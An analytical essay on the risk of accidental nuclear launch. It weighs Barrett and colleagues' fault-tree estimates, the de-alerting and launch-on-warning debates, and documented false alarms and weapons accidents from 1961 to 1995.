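The choice between postures had a much larger effect in Marsh's calculations. She counted about one serious false alarm a year, so under a launch-on-warning posture, a president might have to decide about that often whether to launch in response to a false alarm. Under a launch-under-attack posture, a president would face that decision only if satellites and radars gave matching false alarms at nearly the same time. Marsh calculated that two independent alarms would fall within 27 minutes of each other only once in about 19,500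 years.

That result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later paper for RAND, that requiring two types of sensor does not screen out errors that arise elsewhere in the system. In 1980 a faulty computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment produced warnings of missiles that no sensor had detected. A real rocket that resembled an attacking missile could also cause false alarms from satellites and radars together. If one serious false alarm in a hundred affected both types of evidence, Marsh's 19,500 years would fall to 100. A second sensor would still be a great improvement, but by a factor nearer to 100 than to 20,000.

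### How dangerous a crisis is

In the model, a crisis has an average 2.7 per cent chance of occurring each year and lasts three weeks on average, so crises take up about 0.16 per cent of the time. They account for about half of the mean risk, which makes a day of crisis roughly 600 times as dangerous as a calm day. With medians instead of means, the ratio appears closer to 300.

Much of the difference in risk between crises and calm times follows from what Barrett and colleagues assumed. The figures therefore give only limited support to the view that hostility matters more than malfunctions, even though false alarms are no more frequent in the modelled crises than in calm times. If leaders in a crisis had a 5 per cent chance of launching on a false alarm that reached them, instead of an average of 50 per cent, the risk from crises would fall from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. A day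 of crisis would then be about 60 times as dangerous as a calm day. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, all of the risk would fall in crises.

The leaders' average willingness to launch rises only from one in three to one in two, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the ratio. The remaining factor of about 400 comes from the larger number of false alarms that reach the leaders, mainly because officers pass on alarms from a single type of sensor. The scarcity of past crises may also have raised the estimates. Hostility gives governments a reason to accept weaker evidence, but they set the rule for passing on alarms themselves and could still require two types of sensor during a crisis. The model is therefore more informative about alert posture than about hostility itself.

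Alert posture also seems to contribute to the half of the risk that arises in calm periods. The United States and Russia are still rivals then, but neither expects an attack, while a large number of missiles remain ready to fire on a warning. The model includes no pair of friendly countries, so it cannot show how much of this risk would disappear if the rivalry ended but the missiles stayed ready.

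Dividing the annual risk of a mistaken launch during a crisis by the annual chance of a crisis gives a risk of about 37 per cent per crisis, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent. This seems very high, but the Cuban missile crisis is weak evidence against it. One crisis without a launch is unsurprising if the chance of a launch is one in three, and in 1962 neither country had the satellites and computers that later made launch on warning practical.

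Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) had earlier reached a similar estimate in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They concluded that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis. They also found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and thought that both superpowers expected to do so in a serious crisis. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their decision times and resolution times from the earlier work. Marsh had already criticised a related simulation by Sennott and Crissey for counting every low-level conference as a false alarm and for assuming that an unresolved alarm led automatically to retaliation. Barrett and colleagues avoided the second problem by giving leaders a choice, but they had to guess how leaders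 would choose.

They also assumed that Russia's procedures work much like American ones. Russia probably accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, because the model gives it less time to decide. But if, as Podvig reports, Soviet leaders normally waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, most of Russia's share may not be real.

In the model, crises have only outside causes. In reality, a false alarm could start a crisis, a higher alert could make one worse, and leaders who understood the danger could calm one down. Barrett later pointed out that sometimes only one side perceives a crisis. An example is the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which Soviet leaders temporarily mistook for cover for a nuclear strike. In such a crisis, one government may start to accept weaker evidence of an attack while the other sees no reason to be careful.

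Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They think some of their inputs are too high, but that the total may still be too low because the tree leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any single figure.

### Keeping submarines away and lowering alert

The trends are most useful for comparing remedies, since an error in the estimated overall risk affects the results both with and without the remedy. Barrett and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, countries keep their missile submarines so far from each other's coasts that a missile launched from a submarine takes as long to arrive as one launched from a silo. In the other, proposed by Podvig, countries secretly lower their forces' alert level half the time, and a false alarm during those periods cannot lead to a launch.

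| Median annual risk | No change | One country acts | Both countries act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept at a distance | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Alert lowered half of the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

If leaders would act on a false alarm only in a crisis, moving both countries' submarines cuts the risk from 0.3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. Lowering both countries' alert levels cuts it to about 0.1 per cent.

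Both countries' submarine missiles can reach their targets from a distance, so each country would keep its ability to retaliate but give up its ability to strike with little warning. Each would give the other's leaders more time to decide, much as Schelling's businessman buys his partner a padlock. Proving that the submarines had left would be difficult, because submarines survive by staying hidden. A country could also exploit the other's trust by sending a submarine back for a surprise attack.

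In the model, reducing the number of false alarms lowers the risk less than proportionally, for a statistical reason. With fewer past alarms, there are fewer observed cases of officers dismissing them, so the formula for events that have not happened gives a higher chance that officers will promote the next one. This is not evidence that officers would behave that way, although there are independent reasons to expect leaders to put more trust in a sensor that rarely gives false alarms.

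The study does not estimate how either remedy would affect the risk of deliberate war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where the three authors did the research, said it needed further analysis of this effect before it could recommend either remedy. The missing estimate is central to the dispute over alert levels.

### The dispute over de-alerting

Advocates of "de-alerting" want to make a quick launch impossible, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. Preparing a launch would take hours, days or even months. By then, nuclear explosions or their absence would have shown whether a warning was true.

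In the late Cold War, according to Ford, the United States could launch about 90 per cent of its Minuteman land-based missiles within three minutes of a valid order. By one account, the United States and Russia still kept about a third of their strategic arsenals ready for launch in 2008. American officials have denied that these weapons are on hair-trigger alert, arguing that having the option to launch on warning does not commit a president to using it. Ford accepts that distinction. But Blair argued that the option would be very hard to refuse, because an attack would destroy missiles and much of the communications network that leaders need to direct a retaliation. In his view, leaders who waited could not count on being able to retaliate as their war plans required.

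How strong that pressure is depends on what the plans require. In Blair's account, American planners wanted to be able to strike a long list of targets, which they could not do after absorbing an attack. Soviet aims were more modest in a document Podvig cites. The Soviet military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers this enough has much less reason to hurry, even if its rival's missiles are just as accurate.

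Opponents of de-alerting worry about how it would affect the days before a warning of attack, as well as the minutes after one. If weapons take a long time to prepare, each side has a reason to start as soon as relations deteriorate, and the other may see this as a sign of attack. Whichever side finished first would have a temporary advantage and might be tempted to use it. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on achieving major objectives before Russia had finished mobilising its army. Inspections would not necessarily help. Each side would learn immediately when the other began to re-alert or, if the inspections didn't work, might secretly keep some weapons ready because it suspected the other of doing so.

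Barack Obama's administration accepted this objection. He had promised during his campaign to take weapons off hair-trigger alert, but the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept nearly all land-based missiles on alert. Ford quotes the review's reason, that de-alerting could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

Blair replied that readiness would rise gradually in a crisis, and that a few forces already on alert, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would keep the situation stable. Ford reads this, with some justification, as an admission that keeping some weapons ready is useful. Blair's reply answers the objection to partial de-alerting but not the objection to taking every weapon off alert. The posture that the 2010 review preserved could also allow a race to ready forces in a crisis, because American bombers have been off constant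 alert since 1991 and could be put back on it. The 1991 stand-down does not prove that full de-alerting would be safe, because, as Ford points out, most of the missiles involved were due for elimination and both countries kept others on alert.

The model suggests that if both countries took their forces off alert only in calm times, the mean risk of a mistaken launch would fall from about 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. A race to put those forces back on alert would cancel that gain if it made crises twice as dangerous or twice as common. If leaders would never act on a false alarm in calm times, taking forces off alert then would not reduce the risk, and even a slight chance of a race would be a reason against it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a president would believe a warning of attack in calm times. The historical record gives some reason to think that officers,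 at least, would not believe one.

Some proposals avoid the race altogether. Podvig suggested that a country lower its alert secretly and at irregular times, so that a rival cannot know when to strike or when to start racing. This approach needs no treaty, and it reduces the country's own chance of launching by mistake whether or not anyone believes the alert has been lowered. The protection would fail if the rival could detect the periods of low alert, so Barrett and colleagues recommend continually testing the secrecy.

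The Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament organisation, proposes a rule of "No Launch Before Detonation", under which leaders would not fire nuclear weapons until a nuclear explosion had confirmed an attack. The weapons could stay ready, so they would not need to be put back on alert. A rival could not verify the rule, because inspectors cannot check a president's intentions, but it would prevent a launch on a false alarm even if the rival did not believe in it. In a real attack, the country would lose whatever silo-based missiles were destroyed while its leaders waited.

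How serious that drawback is depends on what a prompt launch adds to deterrence. US Strategic Command has defended the option as a way to complicate an enemy's plans for a first strike. *Launch Under Attack*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that a country would retaliate against a genuine attack in any case, so the option makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. That is sound as regards the decision to retaliate, but it doesn't settle how much damage the retaliation would do. A country with many missiles in silos and few at sea would lose much of its capacity to retaliate if it waited. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn doubted the deterrent value of prompt launch because he suspected that quick-reaction schemes were often a façade and that "the buttons are not really connected". An enemy might suspect the same.

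For a country with enough submarines at sea, a rule against launching until a nuclear weapon has exploded seems better than taking its weapons off alert. The rule removes the main danger that critics of high alert describe, a launch on a false warning, without creating the race to restore alert that their opponents fear. But leaders could abandon the rule in a crisis, when the model implies it would matter most.

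### Postures since 2010

Governments have mostly moved in the other direction. Two later American reviews, in 2018 and 2022, left the basic posture of 2010 in place. Russia widened the circumstances in which it may use nuclear weapons. Podvig notes that a 2024 amendment to its doctrine extended these circumstances beyond ballistic missiles to include reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". A large wave of aircraft could now qualify, so Russian officers have more kinds of event to misread. Podvig still doubts that launch on warning is Russia's preferred option, because the reasons Soviet planners had for waiting have not changed.

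China's posture has changed more. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American group that campaigns against high alert, warned that the Chinese military had begun to argue that China should put weapons on alert for the first time and build a system to detect an incoming attack. The US Defense Department has since described a Chinese posture of "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire after detecting an attack and before the first warhead exploded. New warning systems can be especially unreliable. The Soviet satellite system gave its best-known false alarm about nine months after it formally entered service. Because a third country may now fire on a warning, Barrett and colleagues' tree, which includes only one pair of rivals, no longer covers all the large arsenals.

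New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Barrett and colleagues do not include the number of warheads in their calculation of the risk of a mistaken launch. On their assumptions, a larger arsenal raises that risk only if it makes crises more likely, leaves leaders less time to decide or makes them readier to act on a warning. Adding warheads to fast, accurate missiles could do all three, while adding them to distant submarines might do none. Unlike the New START limits, which added no decision time, an agreement on where submarines may patrol could give both presidents more than ten extra minutes.

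## What the nuclear false alarms show

The least certain numbers in Barrett and colleagues' model are those for how people react to a convincing false warning. Historians and archivists have documented about a dozen occasions when American, Soviet or Russian officers had to react to one. The table compares the best-known cases.

| Case | What went wrong | Relations | Readiness | Time | What stopped it |
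|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volk Field air base, October 1962 | Faulty wiring turned an intruder alarm into an attack alarm | Cuban missile crisis | Nuclear-armed fighters ready to take off | Probably minutes | A phone call and an officer on the runway |
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | The captain took harassment for an attack | Cuban missile crisis | A nuclear torpedo aboard, poor contact with Moscow | Moments | Another officer calmed the captain |
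| Soviet radar, January 1978 | An officer ran training data without telling his superiors | Hostile towards China | Ride-out | Cancelled seven minutes before "impact" | A higher command centre |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A simulated attack reached live displays | Strained | Bombers on ground alert, launch under attack an option | Under six minutes, by the official account | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
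| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip changed zeros to twos | Strained | The same | Doubted within minutes, closed after 32 | No sensor data, and displays that disagreed |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Software misread a signal in difficult light | Very tense | Moving from ride-out to launch under attack | Minutes | A visual check and an officer's doubts |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Radar operators probably never received Norway's notice | Much calmer | Probably still the Soviet procedure | Minutes | Unclear |

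### The Cuban missile crisis

The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered the Volk Field alarm through declassified documents and retold it in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021). The US Air Force had gone to DEFCON 3, the middle of its five levels of readiness, and had spread 161 interceptors capable of firing nuclear air-to-air missiles across the northern United States. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the base fence and raised the alarm. The alarm should have warned other bases of sabotage, but a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack, and the pilots started their engines. A commander phoned Duluth to check, then drove onto the runway flashing his lights and shouting at them not to launch.

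Sagan thinks it would have taken many more steps to reach all-out war. The interceptors would have taken off to look for bombers that did not exist. But each had a single pilot, and little except his training and judgement would have prevented him from firing a nuclear weapon. The crisis was the reason the aircraft carried these weapons, and it made the klaxon believable. One of the pilots later recalled that they had never flown with nuclear weapons before, and that he almost expected to see missiles coming in.

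On 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines sent towards Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo. Witnesses disagree about what happened. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of the submarine's radio intercept team, places the crisis underwater. By this account, the Americans had been dropping explosive charges around the hull for hours, the temperature had passed 45 degrees, and men were fainting from carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. After consulting Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer, Savitsky decided to surface instead.

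In another version, the submarine had already surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said that Savitsky panicked on the conning tower and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo (National Security Archive, 2022). Savitsky couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. On this account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

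Arkhipov's only public account, a 1997 talk titled *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, supports the second setting. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge, and cannon fire beside the boat. Soviet instructions allowed a captain to use conventional weapons without orders if he came under armed attack, so the outcome depended on how he interpreted the cannon fire. Arkhipov said that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. He did not mention nuclear weapons or his own part in the outcome.

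Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov, who did, was trying to defend the navy's reputation. Savitsky therefore probably called for the nuclear torpedo, but this is not certain. The accounts agree more closely that he could have mistaken the American actions for an attack. He had no way to check, because his crew knew about the crisis mainly from snatches of American radio. No warning system had failed. The US Navy was trying to force submarines to the surface, and its methods looked much like the start of a war.

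### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s, NORAD was dealing with ambiguous signals every day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 3,703 routine display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four incidents led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference, which would have included the president.

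In two of those four incidents, the sensors detected something real. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile fired from a submarine off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

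The following March, Soviet forces launched missiles in a training exercise, and the projected landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In these two incidents, officers could not have relied on silent sensors to dismiss the alarm, which contradicts Marsh's statement that the sensors had detected nothing in any of the serious alarms.

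The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much worse. NORAD's displays showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles from submarines alone. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed a simulated attack to the live displays. It calls the popular account, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

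Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter a reassuring explanation, which is in the file forwarded by Odom (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no sign of the missiles that had appeared on the displays. He added that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that commanders had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

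Other accounts are more alarming. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. His memorandum is the better evidence of what the Pentagon told the president, but Brown had a reason to reassure him.

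The best-known story about that night is doubtful too. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Odom phoned Brzezinski to report 250 missiles and then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say it was a false alarm. Notes that Odom made at the time raise doubts about this account, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

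Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told senior American leaders at the time. Brown had treated the same fact as reassuring, since officers had found the error without needing to involve the president. A rival, though, could think junior officers were handling a nuclear alert on their own.

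A chip worth 46 cents caused the false alarm of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to test its communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip started changing some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June, the displays at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

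Hart and Goldwater found that officers doubted the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. But within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had set the takeoff in motion.

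SAC's bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack, so SAC acted on information that its officers had good reason to doubt. In the 1950s and 1960s, some bombers had stayed in the air with nuclear weapons. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that once they were all on the ground, SAC had to raise their alert on any warning, "however unlikely". He stressed that starting the engines was a routine precaution and not the beginning of a retaliatory attack. That was true from the American side, but journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect such an alert and respond with one of their own. An American official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

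NORAD did more than fix the chip. It changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and installed a display that showed its officers what they were sending to other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These changes reduced the harm that a similar fault could do, whereas a better chip would have prevented only that particular fault.

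### How the Soviet Union planned to launch

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported several missiles coming from the United States. Whether the false alarm nearly started a war depends on what would have happened if the duty officer had believed it. Podvig has reconstructed the procedure for responding to such warnings from the accounts of Soviet insiders.

In normal peacetime, the Soviet command system could not physically transmit a launch order to the missiles. An alarm would pass from the warning system to the General Staff, with a label such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". The duty officer would check the alarm and then set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send the preliminary command from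 portable terminals called Cheget, the "nuclear suitcases".

Because that command did not order a launch, Soviet leaders could have issued it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions, and even then the leaders did not have to retaliate. They might have taken a single missile, or even a single explosion, for an accident and chosen not to respond.

If the leaders waited, the attack might kill them first, so the preliminary command also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. Its officers would have to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post had been lost. They could then use the Perimeter system, which sent up rockets to broadcast launch orders directly to the silos. Soviet planners discussed making this process automatic, an idea often called the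 "Dead Hand", but Podvig found that they never operated it that way. A false satellite alarm could not have met the conditions for a launch by either route.

This patience was partly due to each side's weapons and sensors. In the 1970s, American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet planners could expect enough to survive for retaliation. Launch on warning was also less attractive because Soviet radars detected incoming missiles too late to give leaders much time, and satellites would have added little. In the early 1980s, the Soviet military began preparing to retaliate during an attack, but it still expected to wait for the first explosions.

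Earlier errors had not come close to triggering the launch procedure. In January 1978, a commander in the Far East was showing his radar station to a visiting party official and ran its computer in training mode without warning anyone. The General Staff's command post received a report of a Chinese missile attack. In March 1979, another radar treated a calibration trajectory as a real American missile.

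In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. One division-level centre obeyed, while the others recognised the mistake. If each centre had independently had a one in thirty chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey would have been about 64 per cent. Scepticism is therefore more useful when a launch requires several people to agree than when any one of them can act alone. The order could raise readiness but could not launch anything. Savitsky, by contrast, had the nuclear torpedo aboard in 1962, when Soviet weapons did not yet have the locks that would later prevent crews from using them without authorisation.

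### Stanislav Petrov and September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one launch and then several more. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see any missiles in the satellites' visual images. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. An investigative commission later concluded that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

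In the standard account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association, he later said that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The false alarm came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Soviet intelligence had been watching for preparations for a surprise attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, who was then head of the KGB and led the country by 1983, told officers that their "main objective" was not to miss such preparations.

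American officials later took these fears seriously. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". But other documents from the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger for political advantage, for example to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Western Europe.

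Podvig disputes the standard account at several points. The computer had probably already sent the alarm automatically through the whole chain of command to the General Staff, so Petrov could not have kept it from Moscow. He reported his judgement that it was false. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real. If everybody had believed it, the leaders' most serious decision would have been whether to issue the preliminary command, and they would then have waited for explosions that never came.

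If Petrov had reported a real attack, several other checks could still have prevented a launch. Officers at two higher command centres could have questioned his report, and within minutes the ground radars would have failed to detect any missiles. For a launch to go ahead, the General Staff would have had to accept the warning and several leaders would have had to agree on the preliminary command. They would then have had to break their own procedure by launching before any explosion.

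The evidence for this argument is weakest on what happened higher up the chain of command. Podvig writes that documents on Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent", so the lack of evidence that the General Staff believed the alarm is less reassuring than it would be in a well-documented system. The procedure also shows only what planners intended, and frightened leaders might have launched on warning because the system technically permitted it. Podvig's account of the procedure still seems more reliable than the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, which would be true only if his superiors had been ready to abandon the procedure because of an alarm from a new and unreliable system.

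Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are still useful evidence about how people judge warnings. He thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension, and he knew that the satellite system was new and that false alarms happened. The computer had also reported only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve far more. According to Physics Today, he later called this his main reason. If the software had reported a more convincing number, as it could have, he would have had to rely on his doubts about the system and about whether the United States would attack.

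### Yeltsin's briefcase

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and it flew towards the North Pole within view of a Russian warning radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. They detected the rocket, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

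The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to the military leadership during the incident. Many accounts therefore treat this as the only time a national leader has opened such a briefcase in response to a warning. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it then. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. The first news reports also wrongly claimed that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. If Yeltsin did hold a conference, he could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account suggests that he issued it.

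The dispute also affects the model. Barrett and colleagues used a one-in-three chance of a launch for calm times. That figure depends on this single case, and without it their formula gives one in two. Showing that an alarming story was false would therefore raise the estimated danger, which is a good reason not to treat this input as a measurement.

There may be no case in which a national leader had to judge a false missile warning before officers had dismissed it. Carter did not take part in the American conferences, and Savitsky acted without his government. The cases therefore provide evidence about operators, officers and procedures, but almost none about how presidents would respond.

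### Safeguards and luck

People have drawn opposite lessons from the same false alarm. According to a note to Carter in Odom's file, Brown thought the warning system had been "vindicated" in November 1979 because people had contained the errors. UPI (2019) called the same episode a "nearly catastrophic blunder". Every near miss involves both a failure and something that stopped it from getting worse, so we cannot determine whether the system is safe by counting near misses.

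Sagan distrusts the optimistic reading. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the American alarms could have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if the two countries had been in a political crisis. Such a coincidence is plausible. If the Soviet exercise of March 1980 had taken place during the alarm of November 1979, officers looking for sensor data to disprove the simulated attack would have found some real launches. Sagan also argues that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that their organisations had failed. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who has studied the Norwegian rocket incident, also argues that people underestimate the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war.

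A more useful test is whether whatever stopped each alarm would be there next time. In November 1979, officers compared the displays with separate sensors, as the designers had intended, and could do so again. In June 1980 they had the same protection, but they were also lucky that the chip produced absurd and inconsistent numbers. Petrov's visual check was part of the procedure, but it was luck that the system reported so few missiles. On B-59, it was luck that the brigade's chief of staff was aboard that submarine rather than one of the other three and, if Ketov's account is right, that somebody was blocking the stairs.

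By this test, luck mattered most in October 1962. In the later alarms, if one or two safeguards had failed, the others would probably still have prevented a launch. This gives some support to the optimists' view of the later systems in calm conditions, but little reassurance about a crisis.

The three factors that Podvig credits with preventing disaster on the Soviet side may also weaken in a crisis. In terms of the launch condition, the retaliatory posture reduces the harm from waiting, the expectation that nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war makes an attack seem less likely before any alarm sounds, and the operators' distrust of their equipment reduces the weight of the alarm as evidence.

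However, the expectation that war would follow a long crisis makes an alarm more believable once such a crisis has begun. Distrust of the equipment lasts only as long as the equipment is bad, and it could lead officers to ignore a real alarm. In June 1980, after the third false alarm in two weeks, Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this. The retaliatory posture is the strongest protection of the three because it works even when officers believe the warning, but it depends on leaders following the procedure under pressure.

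Missing records make all of this harder to judge. NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980, although its officials thought such errors might happen two or three times a year. An alarm on 28 May 1980, when one display showed 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, stayed out of the public record for decades. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years. Dramatic cases are more likely to become known than minor ones, which makes the average alarm look more dangerous than it was. But officials have reasons to hide the worst cases, so nobody can be sure which way the published record is biased.

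### Comparing fault and context

The American alarms are the best evidence that the fault itself mattered. The same two countries were rivals in November 1979 and June 1980, with similar forces and warning systems. NORAD launched fighters and the president's command post in November, when the simulated attack was more coherent, but launched neither in June, when the displays contradicted each other. Officers may also have responded differently in June partly because of what they had learned from the November alarm. The technical checks in the official reports also had little to do with politics. Hart and Goldwater's three reasons for doubting the June data concerned sensors and displays.

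The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives politics more weight, arguing that low tension made people sceptical of the November warning from the start. That is plausible, but Brown's report does not mention it, and relations had already been deteriorating for a year. Officers may have taken for granted that a sudden attack was unlikely, and so had no reason to write it down.

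The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 provides the best evidence that context affects how dangerous a false alarm is. A wiring mistake and some badly chosen signals brought men with nuclear weapons closer to using them than a false warning of hundreds of missiles did in 1979. The crisis had made an attack believable, put nuclear weapons under the control of pilots and captains, and left less time to check. But these conditions arrived together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hostility from the effect of alert posture. Changes in technology by 1979 may also explain some of the difference.

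The September 1983 alarm suggests that hostility between governments is not enough on its own to turn a false alarm into a catastrophe. Chatham House uses the incident to argue for a friendlier security environment, which would keep uncertainty within tolerable limits. That may be good advice, but the alarm came in one of the worst years of the Cold War and apparently did not escalate. Soviet procedure and the operators' doubts about their own machines were enough to contain it, despite the distrust between governments.

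There is no known case of leaders in a country that launches on warning receiving, during a severe crisis, a false alarm that several sensors appeared to confirm. That case would matter most for the argument about rivalry and readiness. The crisis cases of 1962 involved no launch-on-warning system, and the later alarms came outside an acute crisis or officers quickly found them to be false. Sixty years without a mistaken launch are therefore reassuring about the conditions that occurred, but they are much weaker evidence about a state that has since adopted launch on warning.

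## How readiness and haste cause more malfunctions

Rivalry can change how often things go wrong, although Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis than in calm times. Armed forces that expect an attack keep more weapons loaded and move them more often, so an ordinary fire or crash is more likely to involve a weapon. Governments that fear falling behind set tight deadlines, which leads engineers to test less.

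The best evidence comes from accidents with nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks an accidental detonation would probably not have led to nuclear escalation in most cases, so these accidents are mainly evidence about how rivalry affects the frequency of faults, not about how faults lead to war.

### Armed bombers and submarines

In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air day and night because its leaders feared that a surprise attack would destroy bombers on the ground. Schelling argued that such flights might make war less likely even if they caused more crashes. Keeping twelve bombers in the air all year takes about 105,000 flight hours. At a hypothetical rate of one crash per 100,000 hours, about one armed bomber would crash each year.

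On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. According to the National Security Archive, the forces of the break-up pulled the cords that connected one bomb to the cockpit, its parachute opened and its battery started. The bomb did not detonate because one switch was still set to "safe". The Union of Concerned Scientists counts five of the bomb's six safety devices as having failed, but most of those five had reacted as designed to what looked like a deliberate release.

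In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. A third bomb landed almost intact, and the Navy recovered the fourth from the sea. In January 1968 a B-52 with four bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and again spread plutonium. The United States ended the airborne alert the next day. By then it had hundreds of missiles in silos and on submarines, so it no longer needed bombers in the air to be sure of retaliating.

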